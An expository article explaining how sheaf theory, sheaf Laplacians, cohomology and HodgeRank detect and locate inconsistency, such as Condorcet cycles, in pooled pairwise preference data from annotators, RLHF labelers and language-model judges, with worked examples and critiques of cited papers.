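# Sheaf-theoretic and topological tools for finding inconsistency in distributed preference data

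## What does it mean for local judgments to be globally inconsistent?

Preference data record which of several things somebody prefers. One person can rarely judge every item, so each person, or each language model standing in for a person, judges a few, and an analyst tries to combine the judgments into one ranking. Sometimes the judgments do not fit together. Sheaf theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when local information fits together into a whole. Jean Leray laid its foundations as a prisoner of war in Austria (Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues, 2025, *Sheaf theory*). Researchers now apply it to rankings, along with related tools from topology, the study of shape and in particular of loops.

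Three items and three sources (whoever supplies the judgments) are enough to show the problem. Source 1 sees A and B and prefers A. Source 2 sees B and C and prefers B. Source 3 sees A and C and prefers C. No two sources judged the same pair, so no two contradict each other. But no ranking fits all three judgments, because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, and source 3 prefers C to A. Of the six possible rankings, three fit two of the judgments and three fit only one. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) uses this case to show a conflict that cannot be found by comparing sources two at a time.

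### Comparisons, orders and cycles

Each of the three judgments is a pairwise comparison, in which a source picks one of two items. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) represents a language model judge as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the two. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give several reasons for working with pairs. People struggle to rank more than five to nine things at once. Star ratings depend on what each rater means by four stars, and comparisons avoid some of that arbitrariness. In tennis tournaments and wine tastings, pairwise comparisons are the only data available.

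A ranking without ties is a total order. For any two items, one is above the other, and the relation is transitive, meaning that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. Transitivity reduces the number of comparisons needed, because someone who knows that A beats B and B beats C can infer that A beats C. In the three-source example, somebody compared A and C anyway and put C above A, which contradicts that inference.

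The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described the classic failure of transitivity in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard version, in which one third of a group ranks A over B over C, another third ranks B over C over A, and the rest rank C over A over B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This loop in majority preference is called a Condorcet cycle. No single ranking of A, B and C agrees with all three majority preferences, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

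The three-source example produces the same loop as Condorcet's, but each "majority" is a single source. Condorcet's voters disagree directly, since two people from different thirds can both judge A against B, for example, and give opposite answers. No two of the three sources judge the same pair, so they cannot disagree in this way.

### Where such data arise

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Labelers compare pairs of responses. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then tune the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. They normally fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends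 only on the difference between their scores. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that standard pipelines pool all labelers' judgments before fitting.

Giving each response a single score forces the resulting preferences to be transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) traces this limitation through several variants of the method. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, some reward model agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

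The fitting procedure still returns scores when the judgments form a cycle, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that those scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. In the three-source example, A ranks first if source 3's judgment is missing, B if source 1's is missing, and C if source 2's is missing. With all three judgments included, the Bradley–Terry fit gives every item the same score by symmetry, just as it would for three items of equal quality.

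Model judges produce the same kind of data. *Who can we trust?* (2026) pools comparisons from several judges of differing reliability and treats cycles as a known problem in the field. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that language models' pairwise preferences are often intransitive, and more often when the items are close in quality.

Systems of subagents are designed to divide questions, and the resulting local judgments can be probabilities as well as rankings. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialist models that each estimated the probability that the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50. Each estimate was an acceptable probability on its own, and no specialist knew that the sectors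 were exhaustive.

### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

The word covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one can do harm in another.

Two sources may judge the same pair of responses differently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked for such disagreements in datasets with several annotators per pair. In one of them, HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judge each pair, and they disagreed on 24% of pairs, leaving aside those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Often nobody has made a mistake, and *Hidden Consensus* lists ambiguity, subjective interpretation and differing values among the causes. Counting is enough to find the disagreements, and a vote can settle them. But if the prompt was ambiguous, rewriting it is better, and if the annotators hold different values, a vote erases the minority's answer, so it may be wiser to record both answers.

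A single source may also contradict itself. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents individual model judges that prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Others rate X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, yet do not rate X equal to Z. Jiang and colleagues point out that this can happen without carelessness when the source uses several criteria. Suppose a judge weighs accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever response wins on two of the three. If the responses rank A-B-C on accuracy, B-C-A on brevity and C-A-B on tone, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The remedy is to ask that source about one criterion at a time, since adding more sources would only hide the problem.

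In the three-source example, the cycle appears only when the judgments are pooled, so the analyst can't single out one source to correct. The analyst can pick a rule that produces a ranking anyway, give up on a single ranking, or collect the missing judgments. Collecting them always turns the cycle into a direct disagreement between specific sources about a specific pair. Suppose the analyst asks source 1 where C belongs, and source 1 still prefers A over B. Of its three possible answers, A over B over C contradicts source 3, C over A over B contradicts source 2, and A over C over B contradicts both.

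Inconsistency can also come from random error, where the same source gives different answers when shown the same pair twice. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that how much this matters depends on how far apart the items' scores are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better item wins 55% of the time when the score gap is 0.2, so flips are expected and average out over many comparisons. When the gap is 3, the better item wins 95% of the time, so a flip is strong evidence of a real error. Such errors tend to push an item's score in one direction and bias the ranking, which flips between close pairs do not. Repeating comparisons therefore works well for close pairs but does little to correct judges that misread clear cases.

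Some instability is not noise around a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counted cases in which an annotator's scores for two similar prompts and responses differed by at least 15 points, and found them routine for the typical annotator in two datasets. If an annotator has no settled preference, averaging their scores gives a precise number that does not represent one.

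These situations can produce the same data. If A, B and C are equally good and each source answers by tossing a coin, the three answers form a cycle one time in four. So with only one judgment per pair, the three-source data are not enough to tell whether the cycle comes from chance, differing values or one bad judgment. Jiang and colleagues also warn against assuming that cycles are errors, since they may be a real feature of what people prefer.

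### Two graphs of the same data

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Preference data give rise to two graphs. In the comparison graph, which Jiang and colleagues use, the vertices are items, and an edge joins two items if someone compared them. In the source graph, which Sargsyan uses, the vertices are sources, and an edge joins two sources that must agree about the items they share.

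```
Comparison graph (vertices are items)   Source graph (vertices are sources)

             A                                    1
            / \                                  / \
  1: A > B /   \ 3: C > A               share B /   \ share A
          /     \                              /     \
         B-------C                            2-------3
         2: B > C                              share C
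```

In the comparison graph, the preferences form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. In the source graph, every edge is consistent. Sources 1 and 2, for example, share only B, so they have no ordering to disagree about.

Condorcet's voters give the same loop on the comparison graph, but a very different source graph. If we take one voter from each third, all three edges of the source graph are in conflict, because every two voters rank some pair oppositely. The comparison graph does not distinguish the two cases because pooling preferences discards the record of who judged what. A method that works on the pooled graph can identify suspect pairs of items but, as Sargsyan observes, not suspect sources. The source graph can identify pairs of sources that clash. An edge in it is possible only between two sources that have an item in common, and the analyst must decide which of these overlaps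 should require agreement.

Pairwise checks can miss the conflict because the source graph contains a triangle. Heng (2026), who studies teams of AI agents, applies a theorem from database theory to this problem in *Global Coherence*. If the overlaps between the parties form a tree, which has no loops, then judgments that agree pairwise can always be combined into a consistent whole. If the overlaps contain a loop, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, if source 3 ranked C and D instead of A and C, the overlaps would form a chain from source 1 to source 2 to source 3, and a common ranking would exist whatever the three preferred.

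Checking larger groups of sources can still miss an inconsistency. For example, eleven sources might each judge a different neighbouring pair in a ring of eleven items, and each prefer the next item clockwise. No ranking fits all eleven judgments, although any ten of them fit some ranking. Heng proves more generally that, on loops, no fixed group size is always large enough to detect inconsistency.

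### What a sheaf adds

A cellular sheaf attaches a set of possible data, called a stalk, to every vertex and edge of the source graph so that the graph can be checked by rule. Source 1 judges A and B, so its stalk has two members, "A over B" and "B over A". Sources 1 and 2 share only item B, so the stalk on the edge between them has one member, the trivial ranking of B alone.

For each vertex and each edge it touches, a restriction map specifies how the vertex's data appear on that edge. For rankings, the map drops the items that the other source has not seen. Ayzenberg and colleagues describe stalks as containers of local information and the maps as the flow of information between them. In the example, the maps drop so much that nothing remains to compare. If source 1 had ranked all three items, A over B over C, its edge with source 3 would include both A and C. Dropping B would leave "A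 over C" from source 1, which would conflict on that edge with "C over A" from source 3.

A global section is a choice of one member from every vertex's stalk such that the two ends of every edge agree. Here, some global sections do not correspond to a common ranking. Each of the three sources has two possible answers, which makes eight combinations. All eight are global sections because the edges impose no constraint. The six possible rankings of A, B and C each produce a different combination. The other two combinations are cycles, and the judgments in the example form one of them.

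The literature uses the word "sheaf" in two senses, which differ in whether local states that agree must come from a single global state. In Heng's sense, local states form a sheaf only if every set of them that agrees on the overlaps comes from exactly one global state. Rankings fail this condition in two of eight combinations. Sargsyan's cellular sheaf doesn't require this condition and can be built from any stalks and restriction maps on a graph. Whether its global sections correspond to anything larger is a separate question.

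To detect the cycle, an analyst has to change how the sheaf is constructed. Sargsyan merges the three sources into one vertex, whose stalk is the set of rankings compatible with all three judgments, and this set is empty. The more common approach replaces orderings with numbers, such as a score for each item and a strength for each preference. The stalks then become vector spaces, and the analyst can use two matrices, the coboundary and the sheaf Laplacian, to measure how far the data are from being consistent.

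## How does a sheaf turn consistency into linear algebra?

Once judgments are numbers, an analyst can subtract one source's judgment from another's to see how far apart they are. Hansen and Ghrist's *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves* (2018) builds a general theory on this subtraction. It extends spectral graph theory, which studies a graph through the eigenvalues of matrices made from it, to graphs that carry data. Special cases already existed, and Joel Friedman had suggested the general case, but Hansen and Ghrist say nobody had developed it.

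The theory applies to cellular sheaves in which every stalk is a vector space and every restriction map is linear. Dropping a coordinate, changing units and reversing a scale are linear, but converting scores to ranks is not.

*6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three language-model agents monitor one cell of a mobile network. Agent z scores three quantities from 0 to 100, and agents u and v each score two of the three.

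| Agent | User load | Signalling load | Mobility stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | – | 85 | 55 |
| v | 52 | – | 58 |
| z | 44 | 80 | 57 |

The graph has edges joining z to u and to v. As with rankings, the restriction maps drop whatever the other end has not scored, so z's user load of 44 is left out of its comparison with u.

The analyst chooses the maps, and a different choice can turn agreement into conflict. *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026) warns that someone who fits a sheaf after seeing the results can produce whatever signature they want. It recommends fixing the sheaf beforehand, based on a specification of what the agents must agree on.

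### Mismatch and energy

Let x stand for all the vertex data, stacked into one long column. The coboundary δ turns x into a list of mismatches, one for each edge. On the edge between u and v, with a restriction map F from each end, it is

```
(δx)_uv  =  F_v x_v  −  F_u x_u
```

Swapping the order of subtraction changes the sign of a mismatch but not its size. In the network example, subtracting z's scores from the other agents' gives (5, −2) on the edge with u and (8, 1) on the edge with v.

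The energy of the data is the sum of the squared mismatches, here 25 + 4 + 64 + 1 = 94. The edge between v and z contributes 65, and 64 of that comes from the 8-point gap in user load. *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* (2026) models people whose private opinions differ from what they express, and treats the same sum as the total disagreement in the network.

The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix L = δᵀδ, where δᵀ is the transpose of δ. It gives the energy directly, because

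```
xᵀLx  =  xᵀδᵀδx  =  (δx)ᵀ(δx)  =  ‖δx‖²
```

If every stalk is a single number and every restriction map leaves it unchanged, L is the ordinary graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is then the number of comparisons involving that source, and the off-diagonal entry for each compared pair is −1. *The Sheaf Laplacian* (Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, 2026) lists other familiar matrices that other restriction maps produce, including the Laplacians of signed graphs, in which some edges link opposites.

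The kernel of L, the set of x with Lx = 0, consists of exactly the data that agree on every edge. If Lx = 0, then the energy xᵀLx is zero, and since it is a sum of squared mismatches, every mismatch is zero. Conversely, if every mismatch is zero, then δx = 0, so Lx = δᵀδx = 0. The elements of the kernel are called global sections, and they form the space H⁰. In the network example, H⁰ has dimension 3 because z can hold any three scores, and u and v must then match them.

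Chergui and colleagues also weight the edges by how much the agents at each end can be trusted. Positive weights change the energy but not H⁰, because a mismatch of zero stays zero under any weight.

Low energy shows only that the data agree under the chosen maps, not that they are right. Three evaluators who make the same mistake have an energy of zero. *PAGR* (2026), a proposal for checking the facts that a language model retrieves, makes this distinction between agreement and correctness a design principle.

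### Three evaluators and a reversed scale

Suppose three evaluators each score one response, positive for good and negative for bad, and an analyst compares every pair of scores. Evaluators 1 and 2 should give the same score, and so should 2 and 3. But the analyst compares 1 and 3 on a reversed scale, perhaps because a form was coded the wrong way round, so +1 from evaluator 1 matches −1 from evaluator 3. Here are the matrices, next to those for a triangle with no reversal.

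```
                   Reversed scale on 13      Ordinary triangle

                     x1   x2   x3             x1   x2   x3
δ    edge 12         −1    1    0             −1    1    0
     edge 23          0   −1    1              0   −1    1
     edge 13         −1    0   −1             −1    0    1

L                     2   −1    1              2   −1   −1
                     −1    2   −1             −1    2   −1
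                      1   −1    2             −1   −1    2

Eigenvalues of L      1, 1, 4                  0, 3, 3
```

On the ordinary triangle, scores agree everywhere only when all three are equal, so H⁰ has dimension 1. On the reversed-scale triangle, the rules require x1 = x2, x2 = x3 and x1 = −x3. Together these give x1 = −x1, so all three scores must be zero. H⁰ therefore has dimension 0, and L has no zero eigenvalue. The net change in a score carried once around a loop is called the holonomy, and here it is a change of sign.

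Any evaluators with something to say must therefore clash somewhere, but where they clash depends on their scores.

| Scores (x1, x2, x3) | Energy on 12 | Energy on 23 | Energy on 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, the evaluators are unanimous and the energy falls on edge 13, where the scale is reversed. In the second, evaluator 3 dissents and the same amount of energy falls on edge 23. An analyst who assumed the reversal was on the edge with the most energy would find it only in the first of the three cases. The eigenvalues don't identify the reversed edge either, because reversing edge 12 or edge 23 instead would give the same three values.

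The analyst needs δ as well as L to locate a mismatch, because different sheaves can have the same Laplacian. Hansen and Ghrist give two such sheaves on a pair of vertices, both with the Laplacian whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The data (1, 1) has energy 2 in both. In one sheaf, the edge that compares the two vertices has no mismatch, and the energy comes from two other edges that each constrain a single vertex. In the other sheaf, all the energy comes from a comparison on a reversed scale.

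### Data on the edges

So far the data have been on the vertices and the mismatches on the edges, but sometimes the data are on the edges. For example, a source may report that A is better than B by one point without scoring either. The analyst then puts items on the vertices, treats the reported margins as edge data y, and checks whether any item scores x would produce them, that is, whether δx = y has a solution.

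The two kinds of data call for different diagnoses:

- Vertex data x are inconsistent when δx is not zero.
- Edge data y are inconsistent when no x gives δx = y.

The space H¹ deals with the second. It consists of all possible edge data, with two sets counted as equal if they differ by δx for some x. The cohomology class of a particular y is the element of H¹ it belongs to, and this class is zero exactly when y = δx for some x. Hu (2025), in *Many Facets of Cohomology*, presents cohomology in general as a way of describing when equations have solutions and whether those solutions are unique. H¹ is zero when δx = y has a solution for every y, and H⁰ is zero when the equation never has more than one solution.

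On the ordinary triangle, whose vertices are items A, B and C, there are scores that fit the margins if and only if the margins sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Each margin is positive in this sum if it favours the item being left and negative if it favours the next item.

| Reported margins | Loop total | Size of the unexplained part, squared |
|---|---|---|
| A over B by 1, B over C by 1, A over C by 2 | 0 | 0 |
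| A over B by 1, B over C by 1, A over C by 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A over B by 1, B over C by 1, C over A by 1 | 3 | 3 |

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the first row, but no scores reproduce the others. The third row is the cycle from the three-source example, with each preference given a strength of 1. The last column uses a calculation from *A Sheaf Framework for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which finds the δx closest to y and subtracts it from y. This is the same as multiplying y by I − δδ†, where I is the identity matrix and δ† is the pseudoinverse of δ. The product δ†y is a best-fitting x, even when no exact solution exists. The remainder represents the class of y.

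H¹ has dimension 1 in all three rows because one number, the loop total, identifies any class. This dimension depends only on the graph, the stalks and the maps. The class differs from row to row, so it carries information about the data.

On the reversed-scale triangle, δ is invertible, so any edge data can be produced by some x. For example, the scores (−½, ½, 1½) produce mismatches of 1 on edge 12, 1 on edge 23 and −1 on edge 13, but no scores produce these mismatches on the ordinary triangle. So H¹ has dimension 0 on the reversed-scale triangle, where only all-zero scores agree, and dimension 1 on the ordinary triangle, where everyone can agree on any score.

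### The dimension of H¹ is not an amount of disagreement

Several recent papers interpret H¹ as a measure of conflict between agents. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes H⁰ as the achievable consensus and H¹ as "irreconcilable disagreement". It also states that, when each agent holds a single number, the dimension of H¹ is the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus one, which is the number of independent loops (1 for a triangle). The reversed-scale triangle refutes both claims, since its H¹ has dimension 0 and its agents can agree only on zero.

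The correct count follows from the rank of δ, which is the dimension of the set of all δx. That rank equals the total dimension of the vertex stalks minus the dimension of H⁰. The dimension of H¹ is whatever is left of the edge stalks after subtracting the rank. Therefore

```
dim H⁰ − dim H¹  =  (total dimension of vertex stalks) − (total dimension of edge stalks)
```

With one number per vertex and per edge, the loop formula holds only when H⁰ has dimension 1, as it does on the ordinary triangle. More generally, for a fixed graph and fixed stalks, the dimensions of H⁰ and H¹ rise and fall together. Changing the maps to allow more agreement therefore makes H¹ larger, whereas a measure of disagreement should get smaller. *PAGR* makes the same point with a triangle with three-dimensional stalks, where H⁰ and H¹ both have dimension 3 if the maps are compatible and typically 0 if they are not.

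If ten evaluators each give one score on a common scale and all 45 pairs are compared, H¹ has dimension 45 − 10 + 1 = 36, even if all ten scores are identical. If the analyst deletes comparisons until only a chain of nine remains, the dimension falls to 0. Deleting comparisons doesn't resolve any disagreement between the evaluators, so the dimension of H¹ doesn't measure how much they disagree.

H¹ cannot detect disagreement in vertex data, even if the analyst looks at classes rather than dimensions. The mismatches between evaluators are δx, which is in the image of δ by definition, so their class is always zero. For example, on the ordinary triangle, the scores (1, 1, −1) have mismatches 0, −2 and −2, with an energy of 8, but the class of these mismatches is still zero.

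*Agents That Model Agents* also describes a hidden disagreement in which beliefs match on every link but no consistent global assignment exists. This is impossible for a cellular sheaf, because beliefs that match on every link are themselves a global section. The same group's *6G Reasoning Agent Societies*, published a month later, gets this right. The three sources in the original example do have a related problem, since they had no conflict on any edge and still had no common ranking. But H¹ of the source graph doesn't reveal it. If each source reports only a margin for its own pair, no two sources report on the same pair, so the edge stalks and H¹ both have dimension 0. The conflict appears only on the comparison graph, where the margins are edge data and sum to 3 around the loop.

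Other papers use looser wording. *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) defines H¹ correctly but says it measures obstructions to agreement. That is true if "agreement" means finding an x that produces some given edge data, but a reader could easily think it means agreement among the agents. *Sheaf-Theoretic Planning* (2026) says that a nonzero H⁰ indicates several mutually exclusive consistent states, and that cohomology can identify which agents cause a plan to fail. On the ordinary triangle, a nonzero H⁰ just means that the evaluators could all say 1 or all say 2, which is less alarming than "mutually exclusive" sounds. The dimension of a cohomology space is a single number for the whole graph, so it can't show which agent is responsible, though the mismatches on individual edges can at least show which pairs disagree.

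For the rankings version of the sheaf, Sargsyan states that the number of conflicting edges is not a cohomological invariant. Ayzenberg and colleagues likewise treat the dimensions of cohomology spaces as qualitative properties of the underlying structure.

*PAGR* recommends reporting the energy of the data alongside the dimension of H⁰. If the energy is positive and H⁰ is nonzero, the sources disagree but could reach a nonzero agreement by changing their scores. If H⁰ is zero, no change of scores will produce a nonzero agreement, and the analyst should look for a fault in the rules of comparison.

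### How large is a large energy?

The energy is hard to interpret by itself. Doubling every score quadruples it, and an energy of 4 could be trivial on one graph and serious on another. Dividing the energy of x by λ, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of L, gives an upper limit on the squared distance from x to the nearest global section.

λ is 3 on the ordinary triangle. The scores (1, 1, −1) have energy 8, so their squared distance from agreement is at most 8/3. Here it equals 8/3, and the nearest agreement is for all three evaluators to give the score 1/3.

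On a long chain, λ is small, and the energy can be low even when opinions vary widely. Suppose eleven evaluators stand in a line, each compared only with the next, and their scores rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The ten mismatches give a total energy of only 0.1, but the squared distance from agreement is 1.1. Here λ is about 0.08. If the analyst compared all 55 pairs, λ would be 11 and the same scores would have an energy of 12.1. Energies from different comparison designs are therefore comparable only after each is divided by its own λ. This eigenvalue also determines how fast sources converge when each keeps adjusting towards its neighbours.

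When H⁰ is zero, as on the reversed-scale triangle, the nearest global section is zero, and λ measures how badly the rules conflict. On the triangle λ is 1, so scores with a squared size of 3 must have an energy of at least 3; the scores (1, 1, 1) have an energy of 4. Hansen and Ghrist note that λ also limits how small a repair to the rules can be, since the squared changes to the entries of δ must add up to at least λ to make nonzero agreement possible. Deleting any one edge of the triangle would be enough, with squared changes that add up to 2.

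The largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern of scores that most violates the rules. On the reversed-scale triangle that pattern is (1, −1, 1), which has an energy of 4 on each edge and 12 in total. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto suggest looking for anomalies by checking how much of the data lies along such patterns.

### What it costs to compute

L has one row for every dimension of every vertex stalk. With 1,000 evaluators who each give 50 scores, L has 50,000 rows and 2.5 billion entries. Storing them all would take about 20 gigabytes, but most are zero because the block for any two evaluators who are not compared is zero. If each evaluator is compared with 20 others and the maps only drop coordinates, at most about a million entries are nonzero.

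Finding the mismatches takes one pass over the 10,000 edges and doesn't require L. Finding the dimensions of H⁰ and H¹ takes more computation because it requires the rank of δ. Standard methods for finding every eigenvalue of L take time that grows with the cube of the number of rows, which Hernández and Sánchez-Soto count among the main practical drawbacks of the approach. An analyst who wants only λ can use iterative methods that exploit the zeros in L.

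Hansen and Ghrist also prove that one can thin out a dense graph and, with high probability, keep the energy of every x within a chosen percentage of its original value. The method keeps edges at random, favouring those that the rest of the graph could least replace, and increases the weights of the edges it keeps. For 1,000 evaluators with one score each and all 499,500 pairs compared, a tolerance of 50% leaves at most about 110,000 edges on average. The thinned graph is good enough for estimating the total disagreement, but it may omit the edge that shows a conflict between two particular evaluators.

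## How does Hodge decomposition separate a ranking from cycles?

Reported margins rarely fit any set of item scores exactly. Jiang and colleagues proposed a method, now usually called HodgeRank, that finds the scores whose differences come closest to the margins. It then splits the remainder into cycles around triangles and cycles around longer loops.

In sheaf terms, the judgments are edge data for the constant sheaf on the comparison graph. Each stalk holds a single number, and the restriction maps leave it unchanged.

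### Pooling the judgments

Each source's judgment of items i and j becomes a margin Y_ij, which is positive if the source prefers i to j, with Y_ji = −Y_ij. For each pair, the analyst averages the margins from all sources that compared it and uses the number of those sources as the weight w_ij. The averages form an edge flow, which assigns a signed number to each compared pair. Jiang and colleagues list four kinds of margin.

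| Margin of i over j | Unaffected by |
|---|---|
| Average difference in scores | a constant that a source adds to all its scores |
| Average difference in the logarithms of scores | a constant by which a source multiplies all its scores |
| Share preferring i minus share preferring j | any change of scale that keeps the order |
| Logarithm of the ratio of those shares | any change of scale that keeps the order |

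The last two ignore the strength of each source's preference, so five stars against one counts the same as three against two. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranks language models with HodgeRank, among other methods, and uses the difference in shares, so a model that wins six comparisons, loses two and ties two has a margin of 0.4.

Averaging hides disagreement between sources. If half the annotators prefer A to B by 1 and the other half prefer B to A by 1, the pooled margin is 0, as if everyone had called it a tie. HodgeRank measures cycles in the pooled preferences, so it finds none when the annotators are split this way on every pair.

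### Splitting the flow

HodgeRank chooses the item scores s that minimise

```
sum over compared pairs of  w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²
```

Finding the scores is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown per item. At the minimum, each item's score is the weighted average of each opponent's score plus the item's margin over that opponent, so an item gains little from having faced only weak opponents.

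Three operators describe the fit and what it leaves over:

```
(grad s)_ij   =  s_i − s_j
(curl Y)_ijk  =  Y_ij + Y_jk + Y_ki
(div Y)_i     =  sum over j of  w_ij Y_ij
```

The gradient turns item scores into margins. It is the coboundary δ with the order of subtraction reversed. The curl adds up the margins around a triangle if somebody compared all three pairs. The divergence adds up an item's weighted margins against all its opponents.

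A gradient has no curl because score differences cancel around a triangle: (s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k) + (s_k − s_i) = 0. The residual, R = Y − grad s, has no divergence, so every item in it wins by as much as it loses. For any flow X, the weighted sum over pairs of grad s times X equals the sum of s_i (div X)_i over all items. This is zero if X has no divergence, so the gradient and the residual are orthogonal.

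The residual splits again. Its curl part is a combination of flows that each run around one triangle. Whatever remains has neither divergence nor curl, and is called harmonic. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, shows that the whole decomposition follows from linear algebra once two matrices multiply to zero, as curl and grad do. Because the three parts are orthogonal, their squared sizes add up:

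```
‖Y‖²  =  ‖gradient part‖² + ‖curl part‖² + ‖harmonic part‖²
```

Here ‖Y‖² is the weighted sum of squared margins. The cyclicity ratio is ‖R‖²/‖Y‖², the share of the flow that no item scores explain.

### Inconsistent without being cyclic

Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1, with equal weights.

| Pair | Reported margin | Fitted margin | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
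| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The flow around the triangle sums to 3, and the fit removes 1 from each pair, regardless of which pair is wrong. The fitted scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclicity ratio is 3/9. The three preferences still contain no cycle, because A beats B and C, and B beats C. Jiang and colleagues distinguish inconsistency, which concerns the sizes of the margins, from intransitivity, which concerns only their signs.

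A higher ratio does not mean that a cycle is more likely. If A beats B by 10, B beats C by 10 and A beats C by 1, the order is A, B, C and the ratio is 0.60. If A beats B by 10, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1, the preferences form a cycle, but the ratio is 0.47.

Win-or-lose data make the ratio still harder to read, because a perfect ranking doesn't give a ratio of zero. If every win counts as 1 and the order is A, B, C, then A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1, but additive scores would put A ahead of C by 2. The ratio for a perfect ranking is 1/9 with three items and 0.22 with six, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of items grows. An analyst who only cares about cycles in the order can count them directly. With margins of ±1, the curl of a triangle is ±3 if its preferences form a cycle and ±1 if they don't.

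### Cycles with no triangle in them

Now take four items. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1, and nobody compares A with C or B with D.

```
     A ----> B
     ^       |          an arrow points from
     |       v          the winner to the loser
     D <---- C
```

Every item wins once and loses once by the same amount, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the cyclicity ratio is 1. The curl is zero because the graph contains no triangles. The whole flow is therefore harmonic. Lim calls this a common pitfall and gives a version where a flow of 2 on each side sums to 8 around the loop, but the curl is still 0.

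Suppose somebody then compares A with C and declares a tie. The graph now has two triangles, ABC and ACD, each with a curl of 2. The flow is entirely curl, with no harmonic part, although the four original judgments and the cyclicity ratio of 1 have not changed.

The label also depends on which triangles the analyst fills in, meaning counts as part of the structure. The earlier triangle calculation used only vertices and edges, which is why H¹ had dimension 1. HodgeRank normally fills every triangle whose three pairs all have comparisons. Filling the triangle reduces its H¹ to zero, so a cycle that would have been harmonic becomes curl. Jiang and colleagues also suggest filling only the triangles whose curl is below some threshold, which would leave strong cycles in the harmonic part.

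"Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory" interprets a large curl part with a small harmonic part as a sign that the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. In its example, gourmets disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This interpretation is risky because the harmonic part is always zero when sources have compared every pair, and even a cycle through the top, middle and bottom items then counts as curl.

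Harmonic flows are probably uncommon in dense data. In the ratings Netflix released for a prediction contest, 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of film pairs had no viewer in common. Comparing every item with a single baseline rules out a harmonic part, because the baseline forms a triangle with each compared pair. Lim illustrates this with wheel graphs, in which a hub is joined to every item on a ring.

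Separating curl from harmonic flow can take a lot of computation. Finding the item scores takes time at most cubic in the number of items, but Jiang and colleagues put the worst case for the curl part at the ninth power. When every pair has a comparison, the curl part is the residual and needs no extra computation.

### Six films and seven currencies

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films from the Netflix data. The films' average ratings drifted over 74 months, so the researchers compared each pair of films using only customers who rated both in the same month. They calculated three kinds of margin and checked the rankings against scores from the Movie Review Query Engine, a directory of critics' reviews.

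| Film | Critics | Mean rating | Score difference | Log ratio | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare in Love | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Witness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| October Sky | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The Waterboy | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interview with the Vampire | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dune | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cyclicity ratio | – | – | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.30 |

The 1.15 cannot be a correct cyclicity ratio, because an orthogonal projection cannot leave a residual larger than the original flow if both are measured in the same norm. *Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to match statistics, states that the ratio must lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues may have weighted the numerator and denominator differently. If so, the 0.77 and 0.30 are also in doubt.

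They prefer the ranking based on shares because it has the lowest ratio, and they say it predicts the critics' ranking better than mean ratings do. It does so only narrowly, ordering three of the 15 pairs of films differently from the critics, while mean ratings order four differently. The ranking based on score differences orders only two differently, despite its higher ratio of 0.77. In this small sample, the least cyclic margins did not give the ranking closest to the critics'.

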